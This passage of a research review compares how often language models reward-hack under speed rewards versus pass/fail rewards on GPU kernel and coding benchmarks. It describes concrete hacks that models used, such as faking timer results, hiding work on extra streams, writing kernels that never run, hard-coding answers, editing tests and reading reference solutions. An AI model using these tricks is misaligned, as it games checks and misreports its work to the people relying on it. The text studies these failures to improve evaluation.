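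| Six kinds of missing or useless kernel | Tehrani and colleagues | Own-kernel rule | Yes |
| Nominal wrappers and identity kernels | Yang and colleagues | Own-kernel rule | Yes |

Counting each type separately in each run gives 18 reports. Three concern timing, three the gate, and 12 the rule against leaving the work to PyTorch. By this count, a pass/fail reward on the same tasks would also have rewarded the behavior in at least 13 of the 18. Only about a sixth require the speed term.

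That count shows how varied the hacks were but not how common, and very few developers publish the numbers needed to judge that. Of the seven speed-reward runs found for this comparison, *CUDA-L1* is the only one with a known hack rate. Reports on the others mostly describe examples or precautions. Dai and colleagues, for instance, locked the files that ran the tests and the timer, blocked PyTorch's fallback routines and called the environment "non-hackable", but gave no count of attempted hacks. Liu and colleagues trained kernel models with and without a check for hacking. This tests the effect of the check more directly than that of the speed term.

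The one known rate supports the opposite conclusion from the list of hack types. All 82 hacks it counts depended on timing, so a pass/fail reward would have given the model no reason to use any of them. *CUDA-L1* gives no figures for its other hacks, so the share due to timing is unknown even in this run.

*SOL-ExecBench* gives a fuller breakdown, but its submissions came from agents solving a benchmark, not from a training run. Of the 589 submissions it flagged, 134 replaced the functions that report elapsed time, 100 hid work on extra streams, and 67 saved results during the correctness check and replayed them during timing. Together these make up 51%. Another 44% used lower numerical precision than the task required. Those passed because of a weakness in the gate, but the usual reason to lower precision is speed. The agents' hacks therefore mostly targeted speed, unlike the hacks described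 in training, which mostly avoided the task.

One likely reason is that the models differed in how often they could already write correct code. Before reinforcement learning, the model in *CUDA-L1* had working code for 247 of the 250 tasks. It had almost nothing to gain from a trick that only made code pass, so further reward had to come from speed, whether real or faked. GPT-5 failed more than half its problems when given one attempt, and only 11% of QwQ-32B's attempts were correct. For those models, a call to PyTorch could turn a reward of zero into a substantial one.

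The runs also had different rules. The *CUDA-L1* prompt restricted caching and changes to problem sizes but didn't forbid PyTorch's routines, so using those routines wouldn't have counted as a hack. With so few runs, it's hard to separate the effects of the rules and the model's ability. If ability is the main cause, timing hacks should make up a larger share of all hacks as models get better at writing correct kernels.

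## Kernel training under both rewards

The two rewards are easiest to compare where researchers have used both on nearly the same task. Three groups trained models with 8 or 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton and tested them on KernelBench. One group used a pass/fail reward, another used a speed reward, and the third tried several mixtures. They mostly report results on Level 1, which has 100 single-operation tasks, such as a convolution, and Level 2, which has 100 tasks that chain a few operations, such as a convolution followed by ReLU.

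### A pass/fail reward for kernels

In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Seed-Coder, an 8-billion-parameter coding model, on 14,102 examples of Triton programming, then ran reinforcement learning on 6,302 tasks. The code earned 1 if it passed both its tests and an automatic syntax check for Triton code, and 0 otherwise, regardless of speed.

They also trained a version without the syntax check. The table counts the programs that lacked `@triton.jit`, the line that marks a function as a Triton kernel. TritonBench-T is a second benchmark, with 166 tasks.

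| Stage | KernelBench Level 1 | TritonBench-T |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder, before any kernel training | 10 | 66 |
| After fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| After pass/fail training without the syntax check | 25 | 18 |
| After pass/fail training with the syntax check | 6 | 5 |

On Level 1, training on test results alone made programs without a kernel about six times as common. These counts include programs that failed their tests, so not all of the programs were successful hacks. The increase still has an obvious explanation, since ordinary PyTorch code easily passes the tests and so earns the reward.

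The syntax check removed most of these programs, but the model sometimes satisfied it by writing a kernel and never calling it, or by writing one for ReLU and leaving the convolution to PyTorch. Yang and colleagues saw similar hacks under a nearly identical rule. The uncalled kernel is also one of the six hacks that Tehrani and colleagues found while training GPT-5 with a speed reward, so it has appeared under both rewards.

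When Li and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the reward still rose, but most of the model's programs contained a kernel that never ran. This fits Baronio and colleagues' explanation for their own weak model, which received almost no reward except by hacking.

Li and colleagues suggest adding running time to the reward as a possible countermeasure, the opposite of what the usual claim about speed rewards would imply. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a faster honest kernel earns a higher speed reward than a hack that saves no time.

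### Two tests of the finished model

Two other groups tested AutoTriton, using checks that differ greatly in strictness. Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10% of Level 1 cases. Their check runs each program, records which Triton kernels start, and rejects the program only if none do.

Woo and colleagues used a stricter check that combines fixed rules with a second model that reads the code. The check rejects programs that leave core computation to PyTorch, merely copy data, or skip a necessary step. It found that 35% of AutoTriton's attempts at Level 1 and 99% at Level 2 were invalid. An invalid program may also fail its tests, so these figures are not hack rates.

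Woo and colleagues also measured correctness with and without this check. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts was correct. They trained their own model, TritonRL, with the strict check and a reward that included speed. They fine-tuned its two versions on examples from different teacher models.

| Model | Level 1, strict | Level 1, no strict check | Level 2, strict | Level 2, no strict check |
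|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B, before kernel training | 23 | 25 | 0 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general model | 69 | 74 | 14 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general model | 81 | 87 | 15 | 81 |
| TritonRL, examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| TritonRL, examples from GPT-OSS-120B | 76 | 78 | 23 | 30 |

AutoTriton's jump from 1% to 94% on Level 2 is weaker evidence against its pass/fail reward than it looks, because Qwen3-8B jumps from 0% to 56% and DeepSeek-R1 from 14% to 79% without AutoTriton's training. Many models evidently leave part of a Level 2 task to PyTorch by default. AutoTriton's 30-point gap on Level 1 is more unusual, since the three general models in the table have gaps of only 2 to 6 points.

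It is fairer to compare AutoTriton with Seed-Coder, the model it started from. On Level 2, Seed-Coder produced at least one valid program for 49% of tasks, and AutoTriton for only 11%. On Level 1, AutoTriton did slightly better, with 97% to Seed-Coder's 91%. AutoTriton's training therefore seems to have made invalid code more common on the harder tasks, though Seed-Coder already often produced it.

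That training included fine-tuning as well as the pass/fail reward, and imitation alone can teach a model to leave work to PyTorch. Some of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning examples came from PyTorch's own compiler, and a second model then tidied them. Woo and colleagues show a program from KernelBook, a public dataset of such compiler output, in which PyTorch performs the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. Another model, KernelLLM, learned from KernelBook by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and produced a valid program for only 3% of Level 2 tasks.

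TritonRL gives further evidence that the fine-tuning examples matter. With examples from DeepSeek-R1, its Level 2 gap was 54 points both before and after reinforcement learning. With examples from GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 12 points before and 7 after. Both versions used the same reward design, so most of the difference came from the earlier fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B itself has a gap of 66 points, so the second version didn't simply copy its teacher.

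Some of the code that Woo and colleagues reject is also legitimate on KernelBench, which allows partial replacements. Liu and colleagues cite one program as good optimisation because its own kernels account for 86% of the time spent on the graphics processor. The strict check would probably reject this program because it leaves a convolution to PyTorch, whose library for that operation is very hard to beat. The check also rejects kernels that address no known bottleneck or make poor use of the processor, which are faults of quality rather than cheating.

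This difference in standards explains two results that otherwise seem incompatible. Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's attempts at Level 2 were correct and faster than the reference. Woo and colleagues found a valid, correct answer to one Level 2 task in 100, even with ten attempts at each.

### Changing the mix of correctness and speed

Comparing finished models leaves too many differences besides the reward. In a separate experiment, Woo and colleagues varied the reward while keeping the starting model, training method and settings the same. They used

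R = V × C × [β + (1 − β) × speedup],

where V is 1 if the code passes the strict check and 0 if it doesn't, and the speedup has a cap of 2. With β = 1 this is a pass/fail reward with an extra check, and with β = 0 all the reward for correct code depends on its speed. The table gives the percentage of Level 1 tasks on which at least one of ten attempts met each standard.

| β | Valid | Correct | Faster than the reference | More than twice as fast |
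|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed only) | 100 | 65 | 33 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 68 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 68 | 35 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 34 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 31 | 11 |
| 1 (correctness only) | 100 | 70 | 35 | 12 |

These results are only weak evidence that the speed term does no harm to validity and perhaps slightly harms correctness. Each percentage comes from 100 tasks, so a result of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Woo and colleagues report one result per mix, so the whole range from 65% to 75% could be due to chance.

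The validity column provides very little evidence about hacking, because every reward included the strict check, and a program that failed it received zero reward under any mix. The experiment therefore compares the two rewards with the loopholes most likely to make their results differ already closed.

Counting a task as valid if any of ten attempts is valid also hides large differences in how often models write valid code. One of Woo and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote valid code in 43% of single attempts and their main TritonRL model in 88%, but both score 100% by the ten-attempt measure. One mix could therefore have produced invalid code several times as often as another without the table showing it.

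Their appendix gives single-attempt results for the main models but not for the reward mixes. It includes a related test in which the code was rewarded for either correctness or speed, while the planning text was always rewarded for speed. Both versions reached 100% validity and 78% correctness, again with ten attempts per task.

The ten-attempt measure is more useful for detecting timing hacks because it magnifies rare successes. If 5% of attempts at every task had faked a speedup above 2, about 40% of tasks would have appeared more than twice as fast. The actual figure was 15% under the speed-only reward and 12% under the correctness-only reward. The speed-only model therefore probably hadn't learned a widespread timing hack, provided that the test timer had the same flaws as the training timer. None of the strict check's published rules concerns the timer, so it isn't clear that the check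 would have prevented such a hack.

This is some evidence against the weak version of the claim, but the speed term may have had too little effect to test it properly. The correctness-only model beat the reference on 35% of tasks and the speed-only model on 33%. If the speed term didn't make legitimate code faster, it probably didn't teach the model much about faking speed.

### A speed reward with the check switched off

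Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on kernels written by GPT-5, then trained it with their capped speed reward, once with a hacking check and once without. The check gave no reward to programs that never launched a Triton kernel.

Without the hacking check in training, the share of Level 2 attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the reference stopped rising after about 50 steps. Liu and colleagues applied the check when they tested both models, so hacks didn't count towards either score. A stall would be expected if the model had started earning its reward through hacks, but they give no hack rate for this run, and a different training problem could also cause one.

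One published hack includes a decoy kernel that it never calls, and gets a false speedup by skipping the real computation when PyTorch is in training mode, which is the default. Under a pass/fail reward, this program would earn the reward if it passed the tests, but it would earn nothing extra for speed.

Their appendix does report hack rates for a larger model, Dr. Kernel-14B, which they trained for speed with the check on. On Level 2, the rate fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%, so a hack rate can fall under a speed reward. On Level 1, it was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, which was trained for correctness.

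The speed term probably doesn't explain Dr. Kernel-14B's lower hack rate. The model lost its reward whenever the check caught a hack, and the hack rate counts only hacks that the same check catches. AutoTriton's syntax check let through kernels that were never called. The two models also differ in size, starting model, training data and the number of turns they had to improve their code. Neither rate includes work hidden on an extra stream, because a kernel does start in that case.

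Another difference is that Dr. Kernel-14B's reward had a third term, the share of processor time spent in the model's own kernels. Liu and colleagues added it because the ordinary speed reward hadn't stopped what they call lazy optimisation. The share of programs that at least matched the reference's speed kept rising, but the share with a speedup of 1.2 or more levelled off after about 100 steps. In one lazy program, the model's kernel took up 0.014% of the processor time.

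The extra term considerably widens the reward gap between lazy and thorough programs. Under the original reward, a lazy program with no speedup earns 2.0 and a thorough one with a speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2. If the thorough program's own kernels take 86% of the processor time, the third term raises its reward to 3.06 and leaves the lazy program at 2.0. Li and colleagues' proposed countermeasure was therefore sound in principle, but a plain speed term was too weak to make the model replace the time-consuming operations.

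### The missing experiment

The kernel runs can be arranged by reward and by whether training included a check for genuine kernels.

| Reward | Weak or no check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Li and colleagues: programs without a kernel rose from 4 to 25 on Level 1 | Woo and colleagues: 70% correct, 100% valid |
| Speed | Liu and colleagues: progress stopped after about 50 steps, with no hack rate | Woo and colleagues: 65% correct, 100% valid |

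The weak version of the claim is about the middle column, where the model can still exploit the flaws. Its two entries come from different models, tasks and harnesses, and they measure different things. The right-hand column has a proper comparison, but only after most of the relevant hacks had stopped earning reward.

In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) built most of what a direct test needs. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 programming tasks in six languages, including the GPU language CUDA. They rewarded one version only for correct output, another for running time, and a third for a combination that also gave partial credit to failed programs. All three versions used the same base model, training tasks and evaluation harness. They conclude that the combined reward is more reliable than either simple one, and it raised the share of correct, runnable solutions from 11.1% to 54.6%.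 But they measured correctness and efficiency, not hacking, and a hack that fooled the harness would count as a success on both measures.

A direct test would train the same model separately under each reward, with the same kernel tasks and unpatched harness, and repeat each run with several random seeds. The model should be able to solve some of the tasks but not all, so that it can earn the reward honestly but can still gain by cheating the correctness gate. One of Woo and colleagues' fine-tuned models would be a reasonable starting point, since it was correct in 31% of single attempts at Level 1.

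The harness should keep known flaws in both the gate and the timer, such as the gate accepting uncalled kernels and the timer ignoring work on extra streams. It should also time the code in the pass/fail runs and discard the result, so that a program that crashes during timing fails under both rewards. The rewards could be R = C and R = C + C × speedup, with a cap of 3. Using the standard advantage formula for both would prevent the larger numbers in the speed reward from causing larger training steps.

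A second, stricter harness would count the hacks without affecting the reward. It could try new inputs to expose tables of answers, and time the code again, stopping the timer only when every stream has finished. *AutoTriton*'s uncalled kernels would need a different test, such as the one in *DRTriton* (2026) that replaces each kernel with one that does nothing. If the program's output is still correct, the original kernel wasn't needed. This test would also expose a kernel whose result the program discards, but not one that handles only the ReLU.

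The results should give each kind of hack as a share of all attempts, at regular intervals during training. The formulas predict more timing hacks under the speed reward, but fewer copies of the reference once honest kernels are faster than PyTorch, so the total could rise or fall. A single hack rate at the end of training would not show these separate changes.

Several seeds are necessary because similar runs can differ greatly by chance. Suppose there are three runs with each reward, and three of the six start hacking. Even if the reward made no difference, all three hacking runs would have the same reward one time in ten. With five runs each and five that start hacking, the chance of such a split would be one in 126. Detecting smaller differences would take many more runs.

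The training would take a modest amount of compute for a large AI company. *AutoTriton*'s reinforcement learning took about 32 hours on 16 GPUs, or 512 GPU-hours. Ten runs of that length would take about 5,100 GPU-hours, plus whatever the extra timing required.

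## Evaluations of finished models on both kinds of task

Researchers have published many more tests of finished models than comparisons of training rewards. A finished model doesn't learn from its score, so these tests can show the habits it picked up in training but not what it would learn from a given reward. Those habits may have come from a different kind of reward than the task suggests. For example, a model that learned to hard-code answers under pass/fail rewards may do the same when someone asks it for fast code.

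The score can still influence the result without changing the model. Agents often see test results or running times as they work, and some studies run a search that keeps the model's highest-scoring program.

### Four kinds of task in one harness

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the closest comparison, with speed tasks and other tasks in the same harness. Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5. The models could run shell commands and Python for up to 15 minutes per task, and the prompt didn't mention monitoring.

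The benchmark has four families of tasks, each with six steps. In the data-pipeline family, a model cleans event logs and trains a small predictor on them. In log forensics, it traces a fault through a service's logs, and in multi-file reconstruction, it rebuilds a dataset from scattered pieces. In the performance family, it profiles a program and makes it faster.

The shortcuts were of a kind often found in real projects. In one task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a metadata file that already listed them and copied the list, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. In a data-pipeline task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and found that it never loaded the trained predictor. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the predictor.

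The table gives the share of runs in which a model exploited something like this, whether or not its final answer was correct.

| Model | Performance | Log forensics | Reconstruction | Data pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 15.8% | 14.0% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| o3 | 14.5% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.8% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
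| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

The performance family has the highest average exploit rate, and it has the highest rate for all seven models whose overall rate is above 1%. Log forensics has the highest rate for four others, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have no exploits. These results mildly support the idea that speed tasks invite more hacking, but the lead over log forensics is very small, and log forensics has nothing to do with speed.

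The performance family also doesn't use a speed reward. Thaman grades every step as correct or incorrect, and a program that beats the required speed gets no extra credit. Only one of the six steps sets a speed threshold for the optimised program. The others check, for example, whether the model found the slow part of the program or whether the program works within a memory limit. Some exploits still involved measured speed. In one, the model reasoned that adjusting the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup "without needing the underlying code to be substantially faster".

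The stated sample sizes also can't produce the lowest family rates. Each model attempted ten instances per family, which makes 60 observations if each instance includes all six steps and each step is one observation. Each model also attempted 35 chains, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. These add about nine observations per family if Thaman split them evenly. One exploit in 69 observations is 1.4%. Even if all 35 chains belonged to one family, one exploit in 95 observations would be 1.05%. Yet four models have 16 rates between 0.3% and 1.2%, and 15 of them are below 1.05%.

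The overall figures support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty range of 0.1% to 2.6% is about what two exploits in 275 observations would give. Two exploits can't produce non-zero rates in four families, but the paper reports rates of 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.8%. Thaman may have run more tasks than the paper describes or adjusted the rates. Without an explanation, the family comparison deserves little weight. On the stated sample, o3's lead of 1.3 points in the performance family amounts to less than one run, and the average lead of 0.3 points amounts to about three runs in 900.

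Two other differences in the benchmark are much larger. Each step has a harder variant with the same loopholes but two to ten times as much data, more decoys or tighter limits. Successful honest solutions needed a median of 23 tool calls on the harder variants, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The average exploit rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%, and it rose for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, though a change that small in a single model could be chance.

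The other large difference is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, had an overall exploit rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, had a rate of 13.9%. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But in this benchmark, a model's training and the difficulty of the task both changed the exploit rate far more than whether the task involved performance or log forensics.

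### Optimising real software

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which models try to speed up existing software projects. A patch succeeds if the code still works and gets at least 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that correctness tests and timing weren't enough to tell real improvements from hacks, and added an automatic hack detector. The detector shows GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a set of criteria. GPT-5 judges the patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

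On average, the detector classed 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so about two-fifths of the hacks failed those tests. For o3, hacks that passed the tests made up 30% of attempts. Models stored the results of earlier calls, tailored code to the inputs in the performance tests, or deleted features to make a program faster.

Whether some of these are hacks is a matter of judgement, since storing earlier results, for example, is also a standard programming technique. Shetty and Jain refined the detector by checking by hand hundreds of cases it had flagged. This reduces false alarms but gives no estimate of how many hacks the detector misses.

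When Shetty and Jain raised the required speedup, the share of successful patches that were hacks, as they measured it across all tasks, fell. They conclude that most exploits are crude tricks that can't meet a demanding standard. By contrast, the kernel hacks that fake an 18-fold or 374-fold speedup would clear any realistic threshold. In ordinary software, then, a hack may often give a smaller speedup than expert work, so a reward that keeps rising with speedup could favour an expert-level solution, but only while the model can produce one.

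### Kernel agents and the clock

*SOL-ExecBench*, the kernel benchmark with 589 flagged submissions, has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. The chip maker NVIDIA developed it and had AI agents work on the tasks in rounds to produce strong kernels for later comparison. Each round could build on the valid kernels from the last. The harness rejected the hacks it detected, so those hacks couldn't spread to later rounds as high-scoring kernels could in *CUDA-L1*.

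About half of the flagged submissions used one of three main tricks to distort the timing, and another 44% computed at lower precision than the task required. The remaining 29 fell into three rarer kinds, which also hid work from the timer or skipped the work after an initial correctness check. If each submission appears only once, 330 of the 589 flagged submissions, or 56%, gave a false measurement of speed. These made up 8.1% of all submissions.

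Using lower precision is less clearly a hack, because it really does make a kernel faster, and the benchmark sometimes allows it if the result stays within tight error limits.

Some of the clock hacks may have begun as mistakes. In one case, the agent's code recorded a sequence of GPU operations so that it could replay them quickly. A stream setting didn't reach one component, so the recording was empty. The first run produced the right answer, but the timed replays did almost nothing. A programmer could make the same mistake, and it would look like a remarkable speedup.

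The benchmark's score is also a useful test of what it means to cap a speed reward. If T is the kernel's time, B the time of a strong baseline and L the shortest time the hardware should theoretically need, then

score = 1 / (1 + (T − L) / (B − L)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100. An honest kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. A hack with a reported time of 5 microseconds would score 10, because the formula gives scores above 1 for times below the limit, which are physically impossible. The developers therefore treat any such time as a reason to inspect the kernel or recheck the limit. A hack with a reported time of 55 microseconds would score 0.91 and would not prompt either check.

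### A much looser definition of hacking

The highest published rates for kernels come from a workshop paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 43 optimisation tasks from KernelBench and ten from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests on problems such as scheduling and packing. Each run lasted 100 steps, and a search program used a public score to choose which code to develop further. A private score then measured whether the improvements carried over to more demanding use.

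In the study, an optimisation counted as a hack if it improved the public score but not the private one. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were hacks.

For kernels, the public score was the kernel's speedup on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. Many kernels that are really faster could fail this test. Suppose an activation function takes 1% of the training time. Doubling its speed shortens training by 0.5%, which ordinary timing noise can easily hide. If the measured training speed was no higher than before, the study would count the kernel as a hack. It would also count a kernel as a hack if it broke training, for example because it didn't support gradient calculations. That is a serious fault, but it could be a bug or an ordinary limitation.

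The comparison with ALE-Bench can't separate speed rewards from pass/fail rewards either, because both benchmarks score solutions on a scale. Their private tests also differ in severity, since an ALE-Bench program faced more cases of the same problem, while a kernel had to help in a different and much larger program. The rates are also uncertain because there were only ten contest tasks, and Gemini's was 43.3%, plus or minus 19.3 points.

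The change over time is more informative, since the definition stays the same. The study measured the gap between the share of KernelBench tasks with a public improvement and the share with a private one. This gap grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Longer searches evidently found many changes that helped the isolated kernel but not the whole model. One would expect this from selecting on the public score, whether the code was a deliberate hack or merely too specialised.

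The study also had the agents review their own search history for signs of hacking. When each step had a 15% chance of being followed by a review, the hacking rate on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. With chances of 10% and 20%, the rates were 81.6% and 79.9%, both slightly higher than without review. Reviewing after every significant improvement lowered the rate on kernel tasks to 59.1% but raised the rate on contest tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%. This irregular pattern suggests that something besides the amount of review also changed these rates by many points.

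### Pass/fail tasks with faulty tests

On pass/fail tasks, the hack rate depends heavily on whether an honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made it impossible for honest solutions to pass by changing the tests to contradict the instructions. Its tasks are software repairs from SWE-bench and programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question.

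A program can pass even the conflicting tests. If one line requires `f(2)` to be 4 and another requires it to be 5, the function can count how often it has run and change its answer on the second call. Models also edited the tests, recognised particular inputs, or returned objects that compare as equal to anything. In the main experiments, models were under strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test, so every pass broke the instructions and the pass rate is the hack rate. The models had up to ten submissions per task and saw which tests had failed.

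In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used mostly solvable tasks instead. They chose 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and put the solution file, the test program and most of the test cases in a folder that the agent could edit. They kept some test cases hidden, used other models to look for hacks, and reviewed suspicious programs by hand.

Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. One asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but the test for one input accepts only (20250126, 1), which an honest program would be very unlikely to produce. Both studies tested GPT-5, and its results depended heavily on the setting.

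| Benchmark | Setting | GPT-5's hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Software repair, one wrong expected answer | 76% |
| ImpossibleBench | Software repair, conflicting tests | 54% |
| ImpossibleBench | Contest problems, one wrong expected answer | 2.9% |
| ImpossibleBench | Contest problems, conflicting tests, loose prompt | 92% |
| ImpossibleBench | Contest problems, conflicting tests, strict prompt | 1% |
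| EvilGenie | Ambiguous contest problems | 44% (4 of 9) |
| EvilGenie | Unambiguous contest problems | 0.7% (1 of 145) |

Changing only the prompt cut GPT-5's hacking rate on contest problems from 92% to 1%. The strict prompt made less difference on software repair, where GPT-5 hacked 54% of tasks with it and 66% with a looser one. It also made less difference for o3, which hacked more than 85% of the conflicting contest problems with a loose prompt and 33% with the strict one. A low rate can therefore show that a model follows a clear warning, not that it has no tendency to hack.

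Gabor and colleagues object that some of what ImpossibleBench counts as hacking is correcting a test that is plainly wrong. The instructions forbade editing tests, but without that rule many programmers would welcome the correction. They also suggest why the ambiguous problems led to so much more hard-coding than the impossible contest problems did with similar tools. The expected answer to an ambiguous problem is correct, even if arbitrary, and a model may be more likely to hard-code a correct answer than a false one. This is a conjecture, since there were only nine ambiguous problems.

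The low rates on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems also depend on the definition of a hack. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded test cases in 2.1% of its programs. Another 20.7% were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions. One searched every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, on the guess that most large test cases had that answer. Counting heuristic solutions as hacks would raise the agent's rate to 22.8%.

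Most of these hacks and heuristics would have earned no reward under a pass/fail scheme based on the visible tests. Two of Claude's three hard-coded programs failed those tests, as did 24 of its 30 heuristic ones. Only seven of the 145 programs, or 4.8%, were hacks or heuristics that would have been rewarded. Google's Gemini CLI had one hack, in which it edited the test program and removed the time limit, but its solution was correct and would have passed anyway.

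### Tests that cover single features

Hacks of this kind are harder to define when the task is to build a whole program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 such tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test joins two tables and then groups the result.

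The study measures hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gaps were larger for bigger programs, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

Much of this gap isn't hacking in the sense used for the other benchmarks. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking in that case, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Less capable models also had larger gaps, which is what we would expect if the gap mostly reflects unfinished work.

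A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision gives an idea of how large the gap between visible and hidden test scores can be without gaming. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it failed to reject invalid programs. Its developer had never used SpecBench's tests, so nobody had optimised the compiler for the visible ones, and the gap of 14.5 points must come from differences between the two sets.

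The clearest real hack occurred on the same compiler task. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

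The search scored programs by the share of tests they passed, so the table, which was a hack, beat an honest program that was partly successful. A strict pass/fail reward would have given both programs 0, since neither passed every test. A score with many levels can therefore favour a hack even if it measures only correctness, much as a speed reward can favour a fake speedup over an honest kernel.

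### Models from 2026

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested newer models on 89 tasks that an agent completes through a command line. The researchers added a folder named `admin` that held the reference solution and the tests, and monitoring programs recorded every access to those files. Any access counted as a hack, so the method needs no judge, but it misses every other kind of hack.

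Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. Asking the agents to avoid any unintended shortcut lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt forbade reading the folder, Gemini still did so in 16.3% of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

It is debatable whether some of the accesses without instructions were cheating. According to the paper, a note in the folder told agents to keep out, but the printed note only explains what the files are for. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. A pass/fail reward would treat that run like any other pass, but a user might not consider it cheating.

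As in Thaman's benchmark, agents hacked more on harder tasks. They also hacked early. With the general warning in the prompt, half of the first accesses to the `admin` folder came in the first quarter of the run. The models that Gui tested usually made an honest attempt first and searched for an existing fix when they got stuck. The timing probably differed because Gui's models had to search for an answer, while the `admin` folder was in the agents' working directory.

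Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on the two older benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each hacked between 78% and 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, but at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. Both benchmarks are pass/fail, so the form of the score can't explain the difference of at least 76 points. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four with the planted folder, but least often on ImpossibleBench.

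Newer models therefore still cheat in some settings, though hardly at all in others. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding, mathematical research, office work and visual tasks, also finds that current frontier models are still highly prone to cheating.

### The same model on speed and pass/fail tasks

A few models appear in studies of both kinds of task, and o3 has the most results. On speed tasks, its hacking rate was 14.5% in Thaman's performance family, and up to 30% of its GSO attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. On tasks with no speed goal, its hacking rate ranged from 7.5% on Thaman's data pipelines to more than 85% on ImpossibleBench's contest problems with a loose prompt. The rates on speed tasks fall well within that range.

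On speed tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits in Thaman's performance family but a baseline hack rate of 84.0% on kernels in the workshop study. Thaman looked for actions such as tampering with files, while the workshop study tested for improvements that didn't carry over, so averaging the two numbers would be meaningless.

Finished models also hack at high rates on tasks where speed plays no part. In Jain's audit of software repair, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in most of its successful attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hacking occurs mainly on speed tasks.

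A fairer test of finished models would take far fewer resources than a training experiment. Researchers could give the same agents the same kernel tasks in the same harness, asking half only for correct kernels and the other half for the fastest correct ones. Each agent would see only the score for its own goal, and the researchers would count clock hacks, weak-test hacks and calls to PyTorch separately. This would show whether asking for speed makes a trained model hack more, but not how much of that hacking a speed reward would reinforce.

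## What happens when the loopholes are closed

Developers don't need a flawless reward if they can spot the hacks and repair the harness. Hacks are easier to spot with speed rewards, because the hardware limits how fast any legitimate kernel can run.

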